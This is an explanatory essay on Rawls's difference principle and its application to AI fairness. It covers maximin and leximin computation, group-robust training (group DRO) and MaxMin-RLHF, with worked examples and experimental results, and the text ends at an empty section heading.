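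The difference principle can be used without either assumption, but the assumptions support Rawls's expectation that following it will usually benefit nearly everyone. He thought chain connection likely in a just society because its institutions serve interests that all citizens share and its offices are open to all. For instance, if the powers of judges help the poor, they probably also help other citizens.

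The table also shows how Rawls's principle differs from leximin. In the column where both assumptions hold, unskilled workers get 5 whether entrepreneurs gain 20 or 40. Leximin prefers 40, because semi-skilled workers get 14 instead of 9. Rawls calls an arrangement like the one at 20 just, though not the best, because everything the entrepreneurs have gained has also helped the unskilled. At 40 the entrepreneurs' gains are excessive, since reducing them would help the unskilled, and Rawls considers this a worse fault than falling short of the best arrangement, other things being equal. An optimiser that uses leximin and can't reach 30 would therefore choose 40, the arrangement Rawls calls unjust.

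### A billion dollars and a penny

Rawls raised an objection to his own difference principle. Suppose a policy would make the rich a billion dollars richer. The principle allows the policy if it also raises the prospects of the least advantaged by a penny, and forbids it if it lowers them by a penny. It seems extraordinary that a difference of pennies should determine whether the policy is allowed.

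The problem appears in milder form among the earlier options, where a single point for Ana decides between A and D, and between A and C.

Rawls replies that the principle is "not intended to apply to such abstract possibilities". Governments choose among laws and economic systems, and can't move well-being between groups in any amounts they like. He thinks that among the feasible systems, they never face a choice like the one between the billion and the penny. The better-off receive more only where this is needed to benefit the worst-off, for example to cover the cost of training. In a competitive economy with open careers and good schools, more people acquire valuable skills, and large differences in pay tend to shrink. So the other principles, applied through real institutions, keep inequalities moderate.

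Rawls's conditions make the difference principle depend on facts about economics and psychology. Some philosophers think basic moral principles should hold in every possible world. Rawls called the study of such principles the "ethics of creation", because it asks what an all-powerful god would consider when deciding which world to make. He thought this was beyond human understanding. He argued that a choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints limit the options.

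Rawls's reply resembles the utilitarian answer about slavery, which he had found inadequate because it made basic rights depend on uncertain calculations. He built the liberties into his principles, but his protection against the penny cases depends on a prediction about how economies behave. If that prediction is wrong, nothing in the difference principle prevents the extreme result. He accepted this dependence on facts, provided the facts are true and sufficiently general.

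### Does AI belong to the basic structure?

Rawls said little about technology. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, counts three mentions in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel argues that the basic structure nevertheless includes technology, because major institutions now consist of people and technical systems that interact. Software helps decide who gets bail, welfare, housing or a loan, and which job advertisements people see. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) follows Gabriel and adds that technology shapes markets, laws and even the family.

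Gabriel gives two reasons for applying Rawls's principles to these systems. The first is that many separate choices, each harmless in itself, can add up over time to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. Institutions have to correct for this, and AI systems that assess people for credit, insurance or social services now do part of that work. They can also make the inequalities worse. For example, when a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, the lender charges more, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The second reason is that these systems can greatly affect people's lives. An automated decision can end someone's food subsidy or reduce their health benefits.

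The argument is convincing for AI that public institutions and large lenders use widely. It doesn't extend to every program that affects somebody. For example, a robot that serves drinks in a hotel would still fall outside the basic structure. Gabriel also applies all of Rawls's requirements to AI systems in these roles. They must be publicly explainable and respect basic liberties, perhaps including a right to privacy, and they should help to counter unequal opportunity as well as benefit the least advantaged.

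Even then, the argument supports judging the institution as a whole, and it doesn't follow that each model inside it should maximise the position of the worst-off. A tax system can satisfy the difference principle through its tax rates, while the officials who apply them treat every taxpayer alike. Rawls wanted officials to apply rules impartially, and a program that calculates tax bills could do the same.

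Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, apply Rawls to the model itself. They see computer science as being in the same state as political philosophy before Rawls, with many definitions of fairness and no compelling reason to choose one over another. In their main example, a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan. It learns from the majority, so it may refuse a reliable borrower because most people with similar characteristics defaulted. They argue that someone who didn't know which group they would be in would want the bank to minimise the largest error the model makes for any group.

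They claim several advantages over the usual approach, which tries to give different groups equal results. A bank can look for people whom its model often misjudges without recording their race or disability, which the law may forbid. It can also discover disadvantages that nobody had thought to measure. And it has no reason to make predictions worse for one group just to match another's.

Their formal definition doesn't quite secure the last advantage. Under it, a model is fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any group than for the others. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of one group and 20% of another, and a second is wrong about 25% of both. Minimising the largest error rate favours the first model, but only the second satisfies the definition.

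Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that Barsotti and Koçer jump too far from principles for a constitution to limits on an algorithm's outputs. Silva adds that the difference principle concerns income groups, whereas work on algorithmic bias usually concerns race and gender. Rawls does define the worst-off mainly by income and wealth, so this objection is strong against anyone who applies the difference principle alone. It is weaker against Rawls's theory as a whole, because he also requires fair equality of opportunity and ranks it above the difference principle. Amazon's experimental hiring program violated that requirement when it favoured men because it had learned from the CVs of mostly male employees.

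The reasons for allowing inequality don't transfer easily to prediction errors either. Barsotti and Koçer explain the difference principle with the example of surgeons, whose higher pay can lead to better care for the sick. The inequality is acceptable because it encourages work that benefits people who have less. Making fewer errors for one group of borrowers doesn't encourage work that benefits the others.

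Rawls's argument for caution is also weaker here, because it depends on the odds being unknown and some outcomes being intolerable. A bank can usually estimate how often its model makes each kind of error, and can replace the model next year. The argument fits better where a mistake is disastrous and hard to reverse.

### An optimiser with a wide choice of actions

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises Rawls's principles, including equal liberty, and then proposes that an AI agent maximise the lowest utility that any human assigns to an outcome, which is the maximin formula given earlier. It warns that an agent that acts only to help the least contented may not be politically realistic.

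This formula omits the priority of liberty. Abolishing elections counts against an outcome only if it lowers the utility of the least contented person. Including liberties in each person's score wouldn't restore their priority, because the agent could still trade them for income. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) comes closer to Rawls. It denies that a single mathematical objective can capture justice, and it separates rights, which no gain elsewhere can offset, from performance measures that designers may trade against one another.

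The formula also compares individuals by how satisfied they are, whereas Rawls compared social positions by their primary goods. Under the formula, one person with very expensive tastes could count as the worst off, and the agent would then do everything for that person. Rawls expected people to adjust their aims to fit their fair share.

Under Rawls's institutions, people know in advance what they will be entitled to and can plan their work and savings around it. An agent that decides afresh each day who should get what doesn't provide anything like this basic structure. An agent could meet this condition by helping to design stable public rules, such as a tax code, and leaving people to act under them.

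Rawls's answer to the penny objection depends most on how many actions the agent can take. If the agent ranks five tax codes drafted by a legislature, Rawls can still say that extreme trades are not on the list. If it can also move money between accounts, change prices and rewrite contracts, it has something closer to the stock of divisible advantages that Rawls said governments do not have. Any machine's options are limited, but an optimiser searches them for whatever scores best. If even one option costs the rich a billion dollars and gives the poorest a penny, a maximin objective will rank it above leaving everyone as they are.

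Chain connection becomes less reliable for the same reason. Rawls expected benefits to spread because laws and offices affect many people at once. An agent that can treat each person separately can raise the lowest position while lowering the one just above it.

A program with too few possible actions has a different problem. If it can only assign hospital appointments, for example, it can't tax the patients who gain to compensate those who don't. Rawls's reason for thinking ties wouldn't matter then fails, so the program needs the lexical version of the difference principle, which he expected never to use.

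Rawls also assumed that people would act justly and do their part in upholding just institutions, and he left injustice mostly to a separate part of his theory. The designers of a machine that relies on people's own reports to find the worst-off can't make that assumption, because a worst-off-first rule gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are.

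## How a maximin or leximin optimum is computed

Suppose a designer has chosen a scale, trusts the figures on it and wants the option whose lowest figure is highest. A machine can check four options, such as A to D earlier, one by one. If the options are all the ways of dividing a budget, there are too many for that, and the machine needs a method that finds the best one without checking them all.

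### Maximin as a linear program

The lowest level is an awkward thing to maximise because it belongs to different people as the machine moves resources around. The usual solution adds one new variable, $t$:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(x) \ge t \text{ for every person } i, \quad x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of feasible options. Since $t$ cannot exceed the lowest level, its largest possible value is the highest minimum level that any option in $X$ achieves. If the levels and the limits on resources are all linear, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even when it is large.

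For harms and errors, the same form is reversed to minimise the largest value. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) assigns people to clusters around a few centres, minimising $z$ while keeping every demographic group's average disutility at or below $z$. A group's disutility depends on how far its members are from their centres and how badly the clusters reflect its share of the population. Each person must belong to exactly one cluster, which makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues therefore pick the centres with an approximate algorithm, solve a linear program that lets people belong partly to several clusters, and then round the answer.

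### Leximin in rounds

Leximin takes a series of such programs. Suppose a tutor has 15 hours to divide among three pupils:

| Pupil | Level without tutoring | Points gained per hour | Most hours the pupil can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gus | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Hal | 8 | 1 | 15 |

Maximising the sum would give Gus all 15 hours, because he gains most from each, and leave the pupils at (2, 34, 8). Maximin instead maximises the minimum, which can't go above 6, the most Fay can reach. Bringing everyone up to 6 takes four hours for Fay, one for Gus and none for Hal. The other ten hours can't raise the minimum any further, so a maximin solver could leave them unused and return (6, 6, 8).

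The usual leximin procedure continues from there:

1. Find the highest possible floor.
2. For each person, find the highest level they could have while everyone else stays at or above that floor. Fix the people who can't rise above it.
3. Find the highest possible floor for everyone else, keeping the fixed people where they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone is fixed.

In step 2, Gus could reach 26 and Hal 18, but Fay can't go above 6, so the program fixes only Fay's level. Her four hours leave 11 for the other two. Raising both Gus and Hal to a level $t$ takes $(t-4)/2 + (t-8)$ hours, which equals 11 when $t$ is 14. Gus gets five hours and Hal six. Neither can now rise unless the other falls, so the program fixes both levels and stops at (6, 14, 14).

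Fixing everyone who happens to be at the floor after the first round would be a mistake. Gus may also be at 6 then, and fixing him there would leave the remaining ten hours to Hal. That would give (6, 6, 18), which leximin ranks below (6, 14, 14).

The procedure can also get stuck if the options are indivisible. Suppose the only possible outcomes for two people are (10, 20) and (20, 10). The floor is 10, but either person could have 20 while the other keeps 10, so step 2 fixes nobody's level. A more general version works with positions in the sorted list instead of named people. It maximises the lowest level, then the second-lowest while holding the lowest at its maximum, and so on.

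The second-lowest level is hard to express in a linear program, but the sum of the two lowest levels is easy. This sum is at least $s$ if every pair of people has levels that add up to at least $s$. Once the lowest level is at its maximum, the sum can rise only if the second-lowest level rises. Extending this to the 50 lowest levels among 100 people would take about $10^{29}$ constraints, one for each way to pick 50 people. In *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) describe an equivalent form, due to Ogryczak and Śliwiński, that replaces all these constraints with at most $n(n+1)$ extra variables for $n$ people, or 10,100 for 100 people.

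*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) uses similar sums to train predictive models, with the errors of demographic groups in place of people's levels. In each round, one algorithm looks for the set of groups whose combined error most exceeds the current limits, and another adjusts the model, giving those groups extra weight. When the model sorts people into categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan, the result is a random mixture of models.

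Recent work applies leximin to much larger problems. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (Bouaachra, 2026) presents three exact versions of the procedure, developed for the telecoms company Orange to route internet traffic around scheduled maintenance. The most heavily loaded link takes the place of the worst-off person. Minimising only the heaviest load can leave either one link or many close to capacity. An operator would much rather have one, because the other links can then absorb unexpected traffic.

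There are too many possible routes to list, so Bouaachra's software starts with a few, solves the problem for those, and adds a new route only if it could improve the answer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) uses the same technique with panels of volunteers instead of routes. On ordinary computers, its leximin algorithm took from one second for a pool of 70 volunteers to 67 minutes for a pool of 1,727. In the largest pool, an older algorithm gave some volunteers at most a 0.03% chance of selection, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%.

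### Why leximin has no score

These methods work because the software can solve one problem after another. A program that learns by trial and error usually needs a reward, which is a single number for each outcome. For maximin, that number can be the floor. Leximin can't in general be expressed as a single number, as Moulin noted, and the standard proof needs only two people.

Take lists in which the lower level $a$ is somewhere between 0 and 1 and the higher level is either 1 or 2. Suppose some score $S$ ranked all these lists as leximin does. For any $a$, leximin prefers $(a, 2)$ to $(a, 1)$, so there must be a gap between their scores:

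$$S(a, 1) < S(a, 2)$$

Now let $b$ be any number between $a$ and 1. Leximin ranks $(b, 1)$ above $(a, 2)$, so the gap for $b$ lies above the gap for $a$. Every number between 0 and 1 would therefore have its own gap, and because the gaps don't overlap, each would contain a different fraction. But we can put all the fractions in a numbered list, which is impossible for all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for the gaps, so $S$ can't exist.

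The proof depends on levels that vary continuously. If every level is a whole number from 0 to 100, a score does exist. For three people it could be

$$101^2 \times \text{lowest} + 101 \times \text{second-lowest} + \text{highest}$$

One extra point for the lowest level then outweighs any change in the other two. According to Hartman and colleagues, Ronald Yager proposed weights of this kind for cases where any two different levels differ by at least some minimum amount. But the weights become so large that with eight people the scores exceed nine quadrillion. Above that, standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number, so some differences between the better-off would be lost to rounding.

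### Scores that come close

Designers who need a number can use a formula that only approximates leximin. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, sets out two families of formulas that run from the average to the minimum. One is the power mean, which for $n$ people with equal weight is

$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

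When $p$ is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest level. For the pupils' levels of (6, 14, 14), the average is 11.3, and the power mean is 9.7 at $p = -1$, 6.7 at $p = -10$ and 6.07 at $p = -100$. With a negative $p$, the power mean gives the same ranking as the formula from Moulin discussed earlier. It also needs positive levels, because if anyone is at zero, the mean is zero whatever the others' levels are.

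Cousins's other family sorts the levels and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the outcome (6, 14, 14) scores 6.8 and (5, 34, 34) scores 7.9. Even with these steep weights, large gains for the better-off can outweigh a one-point loss for the worst-off. A designer who wants leximin will count this as an error, though some people prefer even gentler weights on moral grounds.

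A soft minimum also accepts zero and negative levels:

$$\text{Soft}_c(x) = -\frac{1}{c}\log \sum_i e^{-c\,u_i(x)}$$

A larger $c$ gives more weight to the worst-off person. At $c = 1$, a small gain for someone five points above the worst-off person counts about 1/150 as much as the same gain for the worst-off person. At $c = 0.1$, it counts about 60% as much. The right $c$ therefore depends on the units of the scale.

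Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, studied how closely the soft minimum follows leximin. Its two lowest levels are never more than roughly $(\log n)/c$ below the leximin values, so they are nearly right when $c$ is large. The third level and those above it can stay far too low until $c$ is much larger. Abernethy and colleagues show this with an example in which three people can be given any mixture of two outcomes. If we set the outcomes to (0.001, 0.001, 1) and (0, 0.667, 0.667), leximin selects the first because its lowest level is higher by 0.001. At $c = 10$, the soft minimum selects a mixture close to (0.0001, 0.62, 0.69). The lowest level is almost the same as under leximin, but the best-off person has nearly a third less and the middle person has 0.62 more. Many people would prefer this outcome to leximin's.

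### Ties and errors

In the tutoring example, many ways of dividing the hours give a floor of exactly 6, and leximin's later rounds choose among them. Exact ties are much rarer when the options have been measured separately. Suppose one model's measured worst-group error is 12.31% and another's is 12.34%. If the group's sample has 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves such a figure by about one percentage point. Leximin still picks the first model, even if its error rate is 12% in every other group and the second model's is only 3%, because the tie-breaks that distinguish leximin from maximin apply only when the worst-group figures are exactly equal.

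An obvious remedy is to treat levels within one point of each other as equal. Take three outcomes for two people:

- X is (10, 50).
- Y is (11, 40).
- Z is (12, 30).

X and Y now tie on the lowest level, so X wins because 50 is more than 40. Y and Z also tie on the lowest level, and Y wins. But X and Z differ by two points on that level, so Z beats X, and the ranking is circular. A machine that compares two options at a time and keeps the winner will end with Z if it takes them in the order X, Y, Z, and with X if it takes them in the order Y, Z, X. Rounding every level to a fixed grid before comparing would prevent circular rankings, but then two nearly equal levels on either side of a rounding boundary would count as different.

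Hartman and colleagues avoid circular rankings by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. Under their 2023 definition, one outcome beats another only if it is substantially higher at some place in the sorted list and at least as high at every place below. With a margin of one point, Z beats X, and the other two pairs are unranked. Nothing beats Y or Z, so both count as approximately optimal.

Solvers also make errors. In an example from Hartman and colleagues, two people share one unit, and the best floor is 0.5. If the solver returns 0.49, either person could still rise to 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the step-by-step procedure finds nobody whose level it can fix and may never finish. The version that uses sums of the lowest levels always finishes. If the solver gets at least 90% of the best possible value in each round, the final answer is about an 89% approximation of the optimum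 under their definition, however many people there are.

What "within 90%" means is itself open to choice, because a small concession at the floor can make very different outcomes possible higher up. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, compare three definitions on the same four outcomes:

| Sorted levels | At least 90% of the leximin optimum at every place | 2023 definition | 2024 definition |
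|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 100 (the optimum) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9, 9, 90 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9, 50, 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8, 1000, 1000 | No | No | No |

The 2023 definition rejects (9, 9, 90) because the second-lowest value could be 50 if the lowest is allowed to drop to 9. The 2024 definition multiplies the optimum by 0.9, giving (9, 9, 90), and accepts anything leximin ranks at least that high. It is the most lenient of the three definitions and the easiest to satisfy with a fast algorithm.

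Small errors at the floor can also change how well other groups do, as an example from Diana and colleagues shows. Two models have these error rates, and a designer may use either or a random mixture:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

The exact leximin choice is the first model, because any use of the second raises the largest error above 50%. If the designer overestimates the smallest achievable worst error by 0.1 points, a mixture of the two models becomes acceptable and is chosen because its second-largest error is 25% instead of 50%. Group 3's error then rises from 0% to 25%, and the increase would be as large if the 0.1 were a millionth.

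Diana and colleagues therefore loosen the definition. They accept a model if it would be nearly optimal under some set of small errors in the limits, so both the first model and the mixture pass. They also prove that with enough data from every group, a model that passes on the sample will pass on the population it came from. But how well group 3 does still depends on which acceptable model the training happens to produce.

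The benefit of more accurate measurement depends on the shape of the set of options. Abernethy and colleagues prove that if the options form a region with flat sides and corners, as in a linear program, the result gets as close as we like to the leximin optimum once the solver's errors are small enough. In Diana's example, the errors would have to be small compared with the 0.2-point difference between the models, and a designer usually doesn't know such differences in advance. If the region is curved, smaller errors may not bring the result close to the optimum. In one of Abernethy and colleagues' examples, the third level should be 1 but can come out at 0.75 however small the error is.

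### Expected levels and actual levels

Using random mixtures also requires deciding whether to measure people's levels before or after the draw. Suppose Fay and Gus jointly own a violin. Each week they can either rent it out and split the fee, which is worth 4 points to each, or toss a coin to decide who plays it, which is worth 10 points to the winner and nothing to the loser.

| Choice for one week | Lowest expected level | Expected lowest level |
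|---|---|---|
| Rent it out | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 0 |

Before the toss, each expects 5 points, so the lowest expected level is 5. After it, somebody always has 0, so the expected lowest level is 0. A maximin objective chooses the coin if it uses expected levels, and the rent if it uses the lowest level after the toss. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i u_i\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]$$

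where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways the draw could turn out.

Repetition narrows the difference. Over 100 weeks of coin tosses, each person expects 500 points in total, and the less lucky of the two gets about 460 on average. Renting gives each of them 400, so tossing the coin is better on both measures if yearly or lifetime totals are what matter.

Expected levels are often much easier to optimise than the levels in a single fixed allocation. With 20 indivisible items and three people, there are about 3.5 billion ways to allocate the items. Finding the one that gives the worst-off person the highest level is NP-hard in general, even if each person's level is just the sum of the values of their items. Hartman and colleagues (2024) show that the best lottery over these allocations, judged by leximin on expected levels, is much easier to find. Their algorithm repeatedly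 calls an ordinary solver that maximises a weighted sum of people's levels, changing the weights each time. Each call is simple because the solver can give every item to the person for whom its weighted value is highest. The algorithm then combines the answers into a lottery over a manageable number of allocations. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022) reports the same contrast for choosing a group of people to represent a population, where finding a lottery over groups is tractable but finding a single fixed group is NP-hard.

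A designer may therefore use expected levels because they are convenient, even if they don't suit the problem. They do suit citizens' assemblies, because the chance of a seat is what Flanigan and colleagues want to share out. The lowest level after the draw would be useless as an objective, since some volunteers go without a seat under every lottery.

The error rates each group gets from a randomised predictive model depend on how often the model is drawn. If a lender uses the half-and-half mixture from Diana's example and draws a model afresh for each applicant, groups 2 and 3 will both have error rates near 25%. If the lender draws once and keeps that model for a year, one of the two groups will have a 50% error rate all year and the other will have no errors.

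## Training models on the worst-off group

A linear program can find the highest possible floor exactly, but training a neural network is not a linear problem. Engineers start from a rough model and improve it in many small steps, each based on a few training examples. To make these steps favour the worst-off group, they set up a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The adversary sets how much each group's loss counts, shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

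### The game and its update rule

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $q_g$ for the adversary's weight on that group. The weights add up to 1, and the game is

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The adversary does best against any fixed model by putting all its weight on the group with the highest loss. The learner therefore minimises the largest group loss, which is the equivalent of maximin for harms instead of benefits.

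Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for large networks. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), draws an example from some group $g$, computes its loss $\ell$ and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell} \quad \text{(then rescale all the weights to add up to 1)}$$

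$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast each player moves. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the learner moves the opposite way, and moves further when the group's weight is larger.

Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. If $\eta_q$ is 0.5, one update for each group changes the weights to 28%, 31% and 41%. After ten updates each, the weights would be 2%, 5% and 94% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, training would have reduced the third group's loss by then, and weight would start to shift to the other groups.

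An earlier version of the method picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found that this could be unstable, and that shifting the weight between groups gradually worked better while adding less than 5% to the training time. They also proved that their method approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the method's main use. Without convexity, there may be no fixed set of group weights that produces the model with the lowest worst-group loss. In one of their examples, every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-group loss of 1.0, although another model achieves 0.6.

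### When every group looks well served

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group:

- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise their hair colour. Blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
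- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples contain such a word when the first sentence implies the second.

At first the method clearly helped on only one of three datasets. The researchers trained with it in the usual way until the model fitted almost every training example, then compared its worst-group accuracy on new examples with that of ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI, but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA.

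A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, including those from the smallest group. Once the training loss is close to zero for every group, no group looks badly off and the adversary has nothing to correct. The model still does badly on new examples from the small group, because what it learned from a few training examples doesn't apply to them.

The remedy was regularisation, which prevents a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters or stopped training early. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. Neither model could fit all the training data any longer, and ordinary training gave up accuracy on the smallest group because errors there raised the average loss least.

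These are each method's accuracies on new examples after tuning. Equal sampling, a simpler method, draws training examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
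| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Part of the Waterbirds gain came from a further adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples. This raises the loss most for small groups, to allow for their poorer results on new examples. If $C$ is too large, the small groups do better at the expense of the large ones.

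These experiments show that the method can raise the worst-off group's measured score. They provide little evidence about fairness, because the groups are mostly categories of images and sentences, and a blond man isn't harmed when a model misclassifies his hair colour.

Researchers still use group DRO as a standard comparison. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares it with other methods, including MAPLE, which does about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (91.7%) without group labels on the training examples but scores five points lower on MultiNLI. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than retraining only a network's last layer, although it took longer. On one artificial dataset, the gain for minority groups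 came with lower accuracy for majority groups.

The method is also used where the groups aren't people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are prompts sorted by how often a language model solves them, so the adversary directs training towards the harder ones. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) penalises the adversary for moving far from its starting weights, so it spreads its weight over several tasks, much as a soft minimum gives some weight to everyone.

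### Why one reward model misfits a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to RLHF, where the groups are people with different preferences. The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the annotators, who compare the answers, come from several groups, the pooled data reflect an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies.

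Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that prefers a detailed answer to a concise one 90% of the time, and 20% come from a minority that prefers the detailed answer only 20% of the time. Overall, annotators choose the detailed answer $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of the time. A reward model that fits this figure perfectly is off by 14 points for the majority and 56 points for the minority. It also ranks the two answers in the wrong order for the minority, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

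Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters that best fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ for those that best fit group $u$, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. The misfit is therefore largest for a small group with unusual preferences. A second theorem extends the result to the finished language model, which must perform worse for such a group than a model trained for that group alone.

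### Sorting the annotators and raising the minimum

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group. Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, so the method uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between sorting people and updating the models used to sort them:

1. The designer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
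2. For each annotator, the program multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's choices. It assigns the person to the model with the highest product.
3. It retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the process settles.

If one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.336 and 0.18, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The procedure assumes that people report their choices truthfully, which is a weakness if they don't.

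The method then trains a single language model $\pi$ for everyone, with the objective

$$\max_\pi \left\{ \min_u \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right\}$$

The first term is the lowest expected reward of any group, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The second penalizes drift from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise only that group's reward. This resembles the abrupt adversary that Sagawa and colleagues replaced with a gradual one.

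Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their description of it as an impossibility result for training with a single reward. A single reward can produce the maximin result if the language model can produce any mixture of answers. The model that maximises their objective is then also the best model for one particular weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the same drift penalty. The theorem rules out learning that reward by pooling everyone's comparisons, because the right weights depend on what each group wants.

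### What MaxMin-RLHF achieved

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

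A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the part of the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the sizes of two groups with different preferences and measured how often a single reward model agreed with each:

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
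| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, the reward model was already no better than chance for the minority. The clustering correctly sorted all 60 simulated annotators into two groups after four rounds.

The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 judge, from each group's point of view, how often the trained models' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives these win rates for three pairs of groups, with the majority group's rate first.

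| Pair of groups | Single reward, 1 to 1 | Single reward, 10 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| P2 | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| P3 | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Compared with a single reward model trained on 10-to-1 data, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. But the clustering used equal numbers of annotators from each group, so a single reward model trained on 1-to-1 data is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the second group gained 8 points in one pair and only 2 or 3 in the others. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 7 points. All the differences point the same way, but the evidence that the maximin step itself helps is weaker than the 10-to-1 comparison suggests.

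### Later work on preference training

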